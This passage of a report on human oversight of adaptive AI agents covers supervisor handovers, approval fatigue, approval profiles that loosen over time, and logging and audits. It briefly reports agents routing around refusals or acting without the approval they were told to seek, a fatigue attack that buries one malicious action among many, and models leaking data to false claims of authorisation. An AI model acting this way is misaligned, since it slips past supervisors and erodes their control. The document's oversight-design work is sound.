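The stricter rule is the safest for tasks that are already running, but it should be temporary. If each new supervisor's profile adds to the one in force, the settings can only tighten. If five supervisors' profiles each independently require approval for 20% of actions, the combined profile would require it for 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and supervisors would soon stop reading the requests.

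It would be sensible to apply the stricter of the two supervisors' profiles to each inherited task until the new supervisor has reviewed it, and the new supervisor's own profile to everything else, always within the institutional floor. If inherited tasks make up 200 of the 1,000 actions, B would answer about 41 extra questions after taking over from A, instead of the 205 needed if the stricter profile applied to every action, and would stop about 0.6 more harmful actions. That is still about 68 questions for each harmful action stopped. The extra questions seem worthwhile for inherited tasks because B knows least about them and hasn't started watching them yet. Before the transfer, the system should also show both supervisors where their profiles differ, much as the proposed change to the drone's consoles would have revealed the mismatched levers.

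### Who answers for an inherited action

Suppose B had approved the deployment by hand at 5:50, and the agent carried it out at 6:40. According to *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation*, a nursing handover transfers responsibility for the patient, including legal liability. If this rule were applied literally to an agent, A would be responsible for a decision that B made and A may never have heard about.

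It is fairer to divide responsibility by what each person knew and could still change. B is responsible for the approval and for telling A about the slow tests. A is responsible for letting the deployment go ahead if it was on the list and there was time to stop it. If the system left it off the list, the people who run the system are responsible. When an action runs because of a profile, the manager who chose the rule for handing over profiles is also partly responsible, since neither supervisor approved that particular action.

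This division works only if A has a real chance to object. An approval for an action that hasn't started should therefore lapse at the handover unless A confirms it. This shouldn't apply to actions already under way, because stopping halfway may do more damage than finishing. The log should record who approved each action, whose profile applied and who was on duty when it ran. It should also record when A accepted the handover, so that the two supervisors can't each say the other was in charge.

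### A temporary stand-in

A colleague who covers for B over lunch shouldn't have to rebuild the agent's settings, and B's settings should be unchanged afterward. Using the stricter of the two supervisors' profiles works well for an hour, particularly if non-urgent requests can wait for B.

The stand-in must use their own account. If the system records their answers under B's name, it will treat the change of person as a sudden change in B's tolerance, like the one Ou simulated. A stand-in could give enough approvals in a few minutes to loosen B's profile, and B would not know why the agent now asks for approval less often.

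### Two supervisors at once

During an overlap between shifts, or on a shared project, two people may supervise the same agent. The effect depends on whether one approval is enough. If A and B each refuse 60% of harmful requests and judge independently, the results are:

- If either can approve, the agent is stopped only when both refuse, which happens for 36% of harmful requests.
- If one named person decides, that person refuses 60%.
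- If both must approve, at least one refuses 84%.

Adding a second supervisor can therefore make oversight weaker than having one. Requiring both to approve blocks more harmless work. If each independently approves 95% of harmless requests, only about 90% get both approvals.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) draws a similar distinction in a study of 13 configurations of three coding agents. An added participant can independently hold a power that already exists in the system, or it can become a reviewer on an existing route to an action. In Google's Gemini CLI, adding a model as a reviewer left the system's total authority unchanged but divided it among more participants. An organisation that adds a second supervisor should check which of these two roles the supervisor has.

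Supervisors can also give the agent contradictory instructions. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with simulated users of different authority. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to development of a new model while an engineer asks the agent to continue. The model has to choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100 for choosing the right requests, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1. Conflicting instructions also made models worse at carrying out requests. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 86% to 62% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

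Another scenario tested whether models would protect confidential information from people who, for example, falsely claimed to have authorisation. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score dropped from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. The drop matters for handovers because someone can easily claim that B approved a request after B has gone home. The users and companies were invented, so the scores may not predict failure rates in real workplaces. But Yang and colleagues sensibly recommend that authority come from an explicit policy that others can audit, and warn against relying on seniority alone.

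*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to decide what each user may see and whose instructions have priority. A separate instance of the model then answers each user, and a final check substitutes a refusal for any answer that contains protected information. With four models on the same set of tests, this prevented leaks in all the access-control attacks and improved instruction-following by up to 48.9 percentage points.

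Such software depends on accurate records. If nobody updates the duty list at 6 p.m., it will keep enforcing B's authority all night. Ranking supervisors by authority also doesn't resolve conflicts when A and B have equal rank and want opposite things. In Fan and colleagues' formal model, an action must satisfy the core goals of every user at the highest rank, so no action qualifies if two of those users' core goals conflict. The organisation then has to name one of them to decide, or accept that the agent will stop.

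### Nobody available

If A is late, B should stay in charge until A accepts the handover. If B can't stay, someone on call has to take over, and the agent shouldn't start anything that needs approval until they do. After Nogales, the Safety Board similarly recommended that a backup pilot, or someone equally able to keep the flight safe, be readily available.

Refusing every new action is a good default, but stopping isn't always safe. The drone had a programmed route to follow if it lost contact with the ground. If nobody restored the link, it would circle until it ran out of fuel and then crash somewhere along the route. The Safety Board found that the planners hadn't properly considered what lay under the route, and recommended that it end in a safe place to crash.

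Before an agent starts its tasks, someone should decide how each one can end safely if the supervisor disappears. Overnight tests and invoice copying can continue without a supervisor, because neither changes anything that customers use. A deployment shouldn't begin without one. If a deployment has already reached half of the company's servers when the supervisor disappears, leaving it half finished might be the worst option, so the agent should follow a tested plan to either finish it or restore the old version.

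These plans also go out of date. One drone pilot entered an emergency altitude at take-off and didn't change it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. "Restore the old version" is a safe plan at 6:40, but perhaps not at 9:00, after the new billing program has stored two hours of payments in a format the old one can't read.

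## Noticing when a supervisor's scrutiny falls

Standards can change as much over a few months under one supervisor as they can when a new supervisor takes over, but without anybody noticing. An agent that adapts to its supervisor can then make a temporary lapse permanent.

### How careless approvals loosen a profile

As with the developer who had a Friday deadline, the agent takes careless approvals as a sign that the supervisor tolerates more risk, so it asks for approval less often. The supervisor then has fewer chances to correct the agent by refusing a request. If the supervisor keeps getting less careful, the cycle repeats.

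Ou's gateway would follow such a change quickly because it gives recent answers more weight. Ou compares this weighting to the intuition that "agents earn trust over time", but the most recent answers may be the least careful. Simpler systems have the same weakness. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if a user always approves web searches, an agent could auto-approve them in future.

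The table uses invented figures for an agent that proposes ten harmful actions a week. As before, *a* is the share auto-approved, *d* is the catch rate and *m* = (1 − *a*) × *d* is the safety margin.

| Stage | *a* | *d* | Harmful actions refused per week | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor reads carefully | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| The supervisor tires | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| The system asks less | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
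| The supervisor tires further | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| The system asks less again | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| The supervisor reads carefully again | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.24 |

Tiredness alone would have cut the margin to 0.18, and the learned profile cut it further, to 0.08. In the last row, the supervisor has fully recovered, but the margin is still less than half what it was because the agent no longer asks about six of the ten harmful actions.

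Fewer requests might also help the supervisor read each one properly. But when *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, *d* has to rise from 0.3 to 0.45 to keep the margin at 0.27. *d* could rise that much if the system drops mostly harmless requests, but a profile trained on careless approvals is a poor guide to which requests are harmless.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a slower version of this feedback loop, in which developers use people's approvals to train later models. Tired supervisors tend to approve fluent plans, so training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful reading even less likely. The paper presents this as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

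### Four hundred code reviewers

The most detailed evidence on how people's review of agents' work changes over time comes from programming. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from AI coding agents. The reviews cover seven months of 2025 in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The table compares the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience.

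| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22%. The rise in approvals is smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Even in the last tenth, about half of the reviews left comments without approving the code or asking for changes.

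From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of the reviewers became more lenient, 28% became stricter and 20% didn't change. Some of this movement must be chance, because the typical person did only 17 reviews. Each half therefore had eight or nine, and one different decision changes the approval rate for that half by more than 10 percentage points. But people can have good reasons to become stricter. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious.

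Reviewers became more likely to approve code written by agents, but not code written by people in the same projects. The approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. It was lower still in July, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews.

However, the agents may simply have improved. Their developers updated them during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. Better code from agents would also explain why reviewers approved more of it and commented on it less, but became no more lenient towards human-written code.

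Yu and colleagues think habit is a more likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, since good code also needs fewer comments. Their better evidence is that approvals rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If improvements to the agents were the cause, approvals should have risen with the date. But experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate with a few dozen reviews. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

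An adaptive system would have the same problem. Asking less is reasonable if the agent has improved but dangerous if the supervisor has stopped reading, and the record of approvals could look identical in both cases.

### Limits on attention

A supervisor may also approve more because there is too much to read. Turan simulated this with 125 actions of a coding agent, of which 83 counted as dangerous. A program scored each action's risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests was

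r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle well. With *C* = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to request 25, is 60% reliable at request 45, and reaches the minimum of 20% at request 65.

| Requests the reviewer handles well | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the program sends everything |
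|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending much less than the safest share was also worse, because the program often mistook dangerous actions for safe ones.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, so the simulation can't show that real supervisors tire at this rate or that two thirds is the right share. The formula also doesn't account for the mistakes real supervisors make when fresh or their recovery after a rest. The refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5% during a session, which at least suggests that scrutiny does fall as people work.

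An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In another of Turan's simulations, a program that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time when it followed 50 harmless actions. A program that sent only 26% stopped the attack every time until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear out human reviewers.

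People now often run several agents at once, so the agents compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack a piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or do other work. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

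One paper proves that no rule that ranks each agent's question without looking at the others can always choose the best one to answer first. Its coordinated method accounts for how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, and lets an agent withdraw a question if it finds the answer itself. In 864 artificial cases, the method reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

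In this model, the person's answers are always correct, so it can show how to waste less of a supervisor's time but not how scrutiny falls under pressure. The questions in it are also requests for information rather than approval. An agent can't find its own approval in old records, but it could gather evidence, such as proof that a backup works, that makes an approval request quicker to judge.

Several agents can together overload a supervisor even if each makes few requests. Suppose five agents each make 13 requests to a reviewer who follows Turan's formula with a capacity of 25. By the 65th request, the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, but each agent's log shows 13 requests. An adaptive agent that looked only at its own log would mistake the reviewer's fatigue for tolerance. An organisation should therefore count the requests each person receives across all agents.

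### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Suppose three supervisors each receive 200 requests, two of them harmful. The first refuses only the two harmful requests, for a refusal rate of 1%. The second approves everything, for a rate of 0%. The third refuses four harmless requests and approves both harmful ones. The third supervisor has the highest refusal rate, 2%, but provides no more protection than the one who approves everything.

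A low rate could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything harmful, or that people are approving harmful actions. Among Yan's participants who set standing rules, 148 actions outside the task went ahead, and a person had explicitly approved 133 of them.

The wording of a request also affects whether people approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) when shown a conventional prompt, but only 29 of 120 (24%) when shown a prompt with more information, organised around consequences. Approvals of legitimate requests fell much less, from 92% to 86%. If a company improved its prompts in this way, an adaptive system could easily mistake the extra refusals for greater caution on the supervisor's part. If the prompts got worse, the system could also mistake the extra approvals for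 tolerance.

A supervisor's refusals can also stop because the agent has found another way to reach the same result. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while Codex stopped sending requests but carried on working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals.

Scrutiny can be inadequate even when there have been no accidents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that supervisors can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets past them. If only one in 10,000 actions is seriously harmful, a team could stop reviewing them altogether and still go months without an accident.

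### Warning signs and their weaknesses

Supervisors often can't report a lapse themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% of developers said they paid close attention to permissions. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said of times when they were really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another noticed their lapse only after an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. An organisation therefore has to look for other signs, all of which can have innocent causes.

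| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A long streak of approvals | The agent proposed nothing harmful |
| Response times that are the same for simple and complex requests | The supervisor already knew the task, or left every request open while doing something else |
| Fewer comments or questions | The work has improved, or the agent's explanations have |
| Missed planted tests | The tests were unusually hard, or there were too few to tell |

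Yu and colleagues suggest having someone else check long streaks of approvals. But a rule that flagged every streak of 50 would keep flagging careful supervisors. A supervisor who refuses 3% of requests at random has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row (0.97⁵⁰), and their longest streak in 1,000 requests will typically be more than 100.

Response times are more informative when compared with how much there was to read. Judges' reviews of warrant applications are a loose analogy. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) reports that judges approved 93% of warrants on first submission, which could simply mean that most applications were sound. But the median review took three minutes, and judges spent hardly any longer on long applications than on short ones, which is hard to explain if they were reading them in full.

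Review time should be measured from when the supervisor opens the request. In the study of code reviewers, the median time from a pull request's submission to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments became rarer. The code probably waited longer in a queue, so measuring total time could make a hurried reviewer look thorough.

Comments may be a late signal as well as an ambiguous one. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed about 10,000 comments by the same reviewers and found no steady decline in vocabulary, technical detail or usefulness as instructions. The reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these were about as long and specific as before. Approval rates tended to change before technical detail did, so a dashboard that tracked the wording would probably raise the alarm too late.

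A more complex method, which compared the overall content of each person's recent comments with their earlier ones, did detect change. But when used to predict whether comments came from the second half of someone's record, it scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.71 for always answering yes. It also can't distinguish a careless reviewer from one who has moved on to a different kind of code.

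Planted errors are the most direct evidence of falling scrutiny, but they have to stay equally hard to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 29% of the planted errors of two points and 55% of those of four points. If an organisation switched to subtler errors, its supervisors would seem less attentive even if their scrutiny hadn't changed.

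The experts also changed their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%). They could notice that something was wrong and still do nothing about it. A planted test for supervisors should therefore measure whether they refuse the request, not whether they later say it looked odd.

Twenty tests a month are also too few to track one supervisor's catch rate. If a supervisor caught 12 one month and 6 the next, luck alone would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time. A team of ten would take 200 tests a month, and a fall from 60% to 30% across the team would be unmistakable. Planted tests therefore make sense for tracking the whole team from month to month, and response times and streaks for deciding whose approvals to check by hand.

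*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. People also change their behavior once a measure matters to them. A supervisor who knows that quick answers trigger a check can wait 30 seconds before clicking, and one who worries about streaks of approvals can refuse a harmless request now and then. This is another reason to respond to a warning sign by rereading some recent approvals with the supervisor rather than treating it as proof of carelessness.

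### Breaking the loop

When the signs suggest a lapse, the quickest response is to freeze the supervisor's profile so that new approvals no longer loosen it. Refusals should still tighten it. In the invented sequence, a freeze as soon as the supervisor tired would have kept *a* at 0.1, and the margin would have returned to 0.54 once they were reading carefully again. By the fifth stage, the profile would already have loosened, and a freeze would have kept it that way, so the organisation would have to restore an earlier version.

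A frozen profile also keeps sending requests to a supervisor who is already tired, so the organisation has to reduce the load another way. The Singapore Consensus describes Microsoft's view that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. The organisation should decide which routine actions no longer need approval based on what those actions can do, such as whether they only read files, and not on what tired supervisors have approved.

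Clearer requests would help too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 they had approved a request that didn't show what would happen to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which even an attentive supervisor can't judge from the command alone.

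A system can also separate what it has learned about a supervisor from what it may do. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), feedback changes the agent's beliefs about the user but not its permissions, and the agent can't act outside the conversation if it doesn't know whether it is authorised. *SkillGuard* (2026) lets a user allow an action for a whole session, which stops repeated requests for that action but doesn't extend permission to other files or resources. Under such a rule, repeated approvals of edits to one folder would not let the system edit another.

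*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) calls a similar principle "No Silent Escalation". It requires the system to block, or ask the user about, any action that its current policy doesn't cover. But the user's answers can still extend the policy, so a tired supervisor could widen it while formally consenting to each change. For actions that affect other people, someone else should authorise each extension, based on recent planted tests rather than the number of past approvals. An extension could also expire after, say, three months, so that somebody has to decide whether to renew it.

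Rotating supervisors gives each of them time to recover. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation so no one person reviews too much of the agents' code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests moving people between tasks with and without AI so they keep the skills they need to judge an agent's work. Neither paper tested whether rotation helps supervisors catch more problems.

Rotation also means more handovers. If four people take two-hour turns instead of one person working eight hours, there are three extra handovers a day, and at each one somebody may forget to mention a slow billing program. If the system applies the stricter of two profiles to inherited tasks, every handover also adds requests, which use up some of the attention that rotation was meant to save. A short break avoids both problems if the agent can safely hold its requests and the supervisor doesn't rush through them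 afterwards, for example by approving 40 in five minutes.

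## Recording and auditing what the system has learned

To restore a supervisor's earlier profile, an organisation needs saved copies and logs that show what each version did, so that it can choose the right one. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, looks for logs with no operator ID and logs with no link to a version of the system. These defects would make it impossible to choose the right copy.

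### What to record for each action

Suppose an agent writes to a test folder without asking its supervisor, Eli, who caught 8 of 20 planted tests in the earlier example. An auditor who looks into that write months later needs a record like this:

| What to record | In this case |
|---|---|
| The exact action and the task it served | Write to the test folder, to fix the billing program |
| Versions of the agent and its model | The ones running that day |
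| Profile version | Eli's, version 41 |
| Predicted approval | 0.88 |
| Threshold in force | 0.85 |
| Floor that applied | None for this folder |
| Whom the system asked, and what it showed them | Nobody |
| The answer, and how long it took | None |
| What happened | The file changed, and a backup exists |

A log of approval requests would omit this write. Auto-approvals need the fuller record because no supervisor saw them or can explain them later. If the record left out the threshold, the auditor also couldn't tell whether Eli's profile had loosened or somebody had lowered the threshold from 0.90.

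The predictions need checking too. In Ou's simulation, they differed from the simulated supervisor's true approval probabilities by about 19 percentage points on a standard measure of calibration. An auditor can check whether the supervisor approved about 80% of the requests with a prediction of around 0.8. For predictions above the threshold, this works only if the system still asks occasionally.

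When a person answers an approval request, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording response times, edits and rejections, and whether the request showed the affected resources and the consequences. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. The record should also show where the agent's authority came from. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract it.

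In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a signed record that links each code change to the agent sessions behind it. Editing the record breaks the signature, but a valid signature doesn't show that the record is true or complete, and signing doesn't prevent someone from deleting the record. The format requires an accountable owner but makes reviewers optional, and in the worked example the same person is owner and reviewer. It also has no dedicated field for a supervisor profile or a threshold, so a company with an adaptive agent would have to add them. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, describe a design and report no results from using it.

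### Rules, estimates, notes and model weights

How much an auditor can learn from a profile by reading it depends on how the system stores it.

| Form | What an auditor can read | What takes a test to find out | How to undo one lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Each rule, who added it and when | Whether the rules conflict or miss a case | Delete the rule |
| Statistical estimates | Past answers, weights and thresholds | How they combine for a new action | Remove the answers and recalculate |
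| Free-text memory | The notes | Whether the model follows them | Delete the note and anything derived from it |
| Model weights | The training examples, if someone kept them | Nearly everything | Retrain, or restore an earlier copy |

Hedwig records what it learns in three ways. In a demonstration by Shukla and colleagues, a developer typed an instruction never to write to the production configuration folder, and Hedwig turned it into a rule that ordinary software enforces. It stored a vaguer instruction, to avoid creating new files unless clearly necessary, as a note for the model to read. It recorded approvals and denials in statistical weights.

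Hedwig can display how far each weight has moved from its starting value. When Shukla and colleagues tried it with three invented developers, the weight on the agent's own stated confidence moved towards auto-approval for all three, by 0.27 for the cautious one, 0.49 for a mixed one and 0.81 for the permissive one. An agent that overstated its confidence would therefore get more autonomy under any of these profiles, and nobody would notice this by rereading individual approvals.

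Notes are the easiest form to read, but people can easily overrate them. Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code a written instruction to ask before changing function signatures (the names and inputs through which other code uses a function). Claude Code made both such changes in the test without asking. This was a single run, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* also concludes that enforcement by a language model offers little transparency or accountability.

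In Weber and Taneja's design, corrections first steer the agent as stored examples and may later become training data. The first stage is fully reversible. In the second, the system can trace each update to the corrections behind it, but this doesn't show what the model learned from them. When an agent's actions affect other people, it seems wise to keep what supervisors tolerate out of the model weights altogether.

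### One set of actions for every profile

In the most useful test, the auditor runs a fixed set of proposed actions, with their context, through each supervisor's profile in a test environment where nothing takes effect. This works for every form of profile because the auditor examines only what the profile does. Unlike a noise audit, which tests people, this tests the software.

The table shows invented results for Eli and two colleagues, Dara and Finn. Dara caught 12 of 20 planted tests, and Finn caught 2 of 20. A profile breaches the floor if its result is looser than the floor allows. Breaches are in bold.

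| Proposed action | Floor | Dara | Eli | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | None | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Edit a source file | None | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Edit a test file | None | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Run the code formatter | None | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Restart the shared test server | None | Ask | Ask | Allow |
| Install an outside package | Ask | Ask | Ask | **Allow** |
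| Release a program to customers | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Delete rows from the live database | Ask | Block | Ask | **Allow** |
| Turn off the agent's log | Block | Block | **Ask** | **Ask** |
| Send customer records outside | Block | Block | Block | Block |

The profiles differ on six of the ten actions. Finn's profile has three breaches and Eli's has one. "Ask" is a breach where the floor is "block", because the supervisor could approve something the organisation has forbidden.

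These results come from the profiles alone. The auditor should then repeat the test with the floor switched on, and every breach should disappear. If Finn's agent can still delete live data without asking, the floor isn't working, and the organisation should cut off the agent's access to the database until the floor is fixed. Breaches that the floor catches still deserve attention, since they would take effect as soon as somebody loosened it.

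Some differences within the floor also matter. Under Finn's profile, the system restarts a server that colleagues share, although Finn's test results don't justify extra latitude. Under Eli's profile, it blocks a harmless formatter, perhaps because of one old refusal that Eli has had no chance to reverse.

A real set should have at least a hundred actions. Part of it should stay the same so that auditors can compare months, and part should be new each time in case the developers have tuned the system to pass. If a language model makes some of the decisions, auditors need to run each action several times.

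### Tracing a difference to past approvals

The system edits test files without asking under Eli's profile but not under Dara's. With a method like Ou's, an auditor can look for the reason by removing past answers and recalculating.

Suppose Eli's profile contains the ten approvals from the earlier worked example, all for writes to the source folder, and Eli gave five of them within one minute on a Friday evening. With only the other five, the most probable score for the source folder is the value that maximises 5 log Φ(*f*) − *f*²/8. This is about 1.76, with a variance of 0.94. For the test folder, whose similarity is 0.9,

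μ = 0.9 × 1.76 = 1.58

σ² = 4 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.9² × 0.94 = 1.52

*p* ≈ Φ(1.58 / √2.52) = 0.84

| Approvals counted | Source folder | Test folder | Decision on the test folder at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.94 | 0.88 | Allow |
| Any nine | 0.93 | 0.88 | Allow |
| The five not given on Friday | 0.90 | 0.84 | Ask |

Removing one approval changes almost nothing, so an auditor who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. The permission needs at least six such approvals, and without the ones from Friday, Eli has only five. It's better to remove answers in groups that share a possible cause, such as one evening, one stand-in or one badly worded version of the request.

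The calculation can't show that Eli was careless on Friday. Somebody has to reread those five requests with Eli to find out.

Hedwig would need a different procedure because it adjusts its weights after each decision. The auditor would have to start from the original weights and replay the history without the suspect answers, which is possible only if the system saved the original weights and the history. Hedwig also keeps one set of weights per code repository, so two developers who shared a copy of a repository could be training the same profile. If a system also uses other people's answers in each person's profile, Finn's approvals may have loosened Dara's profile too, so the auditor should remove Finn's suspect approvals and rerun the test for everyone.

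### Changed supervisor, changed system or changed yardstick

Suppose Eli's profile had one breach in June and three in September. Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes. If the person's way of working has changed, the system should observe more and learn from new examples. If the agent has got worse, it should go back to an earlier version and get more review. If the criteria have changed, someone should revise them and rescore the old results.

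Weber and Taneja don't explain how to tell these causes apart. One way is to change one thing at a time:

1. Score June's results against September's floor. If this gives two breaches, one of the extra two comes from a stricter yardstick.
2. Run June's profile on September's software. If there are still two, the software update made no difference to these actions.
3. Run September's profile on September's software. The third breach must come from the profile.
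4. Ask Eli about that action again, with time to think. If Eli would refuse it, the profile has learned from careless answers or from somebody else's. If Eli would approve it, Eli's view has probably changed.

The second step requires an old profile that still runs on the new software. Manufacturers also retire old models, so it is worth saving each month's results as well as the means of reproducing them.

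Between full tests, an organisation can track the predicted approval of one fixed action. Ou did this throughout the simulation, and the predicted approval fell after the simulated supervisor's trust suddenly dropped. A chart of these predictions can show when something changed, but the auditor still has to find out what changed.

A profile should go back to the last version that passed the test if it breaches the floor, or if it learned from a stand-in, a software fault or a spell of careless approvals. Refusals made since that version should stay in force, because they may reflect problems it doesn't account for. If Eli has deliberately become more lenient within the floor, there may be nothing to undo. Rolling back also won't help if the only change is in how the profile is measured.

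Restoring a profile doesn't undo what the agent did under the bad version. Suppose the agent took 1,500 actions without asking during that time. Checking them against the restored profile might show that the agent would have asked about 60 of them, and somebody should review those first.

### Who should audit

Neither a supervisor nor the engineers who built the learning system should be the only ones to audit that supervisor's profile. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers that suggest how to share the work. Real-time oversight means correcting individual outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI-written report. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns over many cases and changing the system. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties.

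The supervisor of an adaptive agent oversees it in real time and can point out mistakes in the profile. A systems team runs the fixed set every month and traces the differences. A compliance officer, who reports to neither of them, checks that the floor holds, chooses some of the test actions and confirms that the systems team has fixed the breaches. Nobody whose work is being audited should be able to edit or delete the logs.

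In Gaube and colleagues' framework, one person could fill several roles. A small company may have to combine roles this way, but it could ask someone from another department or an outside auditor to take the compliance role. The framework includes a template for recording who does what. When the researchers applied it to a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. They tried the template on four kinds of work but didn't measure whether it prevented harm.

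### Logging duties in December 2026

The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems start on the same delayed dates as its oversight duties, the first in December 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems will then have to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use.

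Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Deployers have a matching duty. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the authorities' right to demand logs from providers has also moved to December 2027. The European standard on logging was still a draft when public comment closed in August 2026.

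Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to identify who verified the results only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other systems, lawyers and engineers can disagree about how much the logs must show about human involvement. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors fall short of Article 12 in high-risk work if they omit who delegated what and how people exercised oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) reads the duty more narrowly, arguing that a bare log may satisfy part of it and still be useless as evidence that anyone could oversee the system effectively. The narrower reading fits the text better, since Article 12 requires logs to identify reviewers only in the biometric case.

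A company can keep a lawful log that doesn't show differences between supervisors. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a team that set up a logging system in about 32 hours of work. The system recorded which customer organisation used the AI but not which person oversaw it. Adding supervisors' names would have meant changing the login and logging systems, and could have conflicted with privacy.

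### The profile as data about an employee

A file of predictions about what Eli will approve is personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Eli can ask for a copy and for an explanation of why the employer holds it, who receives it and how long the employer will keep it. The employer normally has a month to answer. Eli can also have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.

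It's unclear what "inaccurate" means for a record of someone's judgement. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his exam script. In 2017 it ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that the right of correction doesn't let candidates change wrong answers afterwards. By the same reasoning, Eli couldn't erase a bad approval. But Eli could have an approval removed if a stand-in gave it under Eli's name, and could reasonably ask for a note that five of the ten approvals came during an emergency.

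Access can also cause problems. A full copy of the log might reveal which requests were planted tests, so the employer may want to retire those tests first. The comparison table contains data about Dara and Finn, so Eli should get Eli's own column and perhaps the team's range, though in a team of three even the range reveals a lot about the other two.

The greatest danger is that a manager uses the profile to discipline someone. Eli has never approved a write to the test folder. The profile only predicts that Eli would, and punishing someone for a prediction is unfair. The logs can also lead people to blame the wrong person. TechDispatch cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure. Finn is more likely to be blamed this way if the log puts Finn's name beside every harmful approval but omits the confusing requests and the workload.

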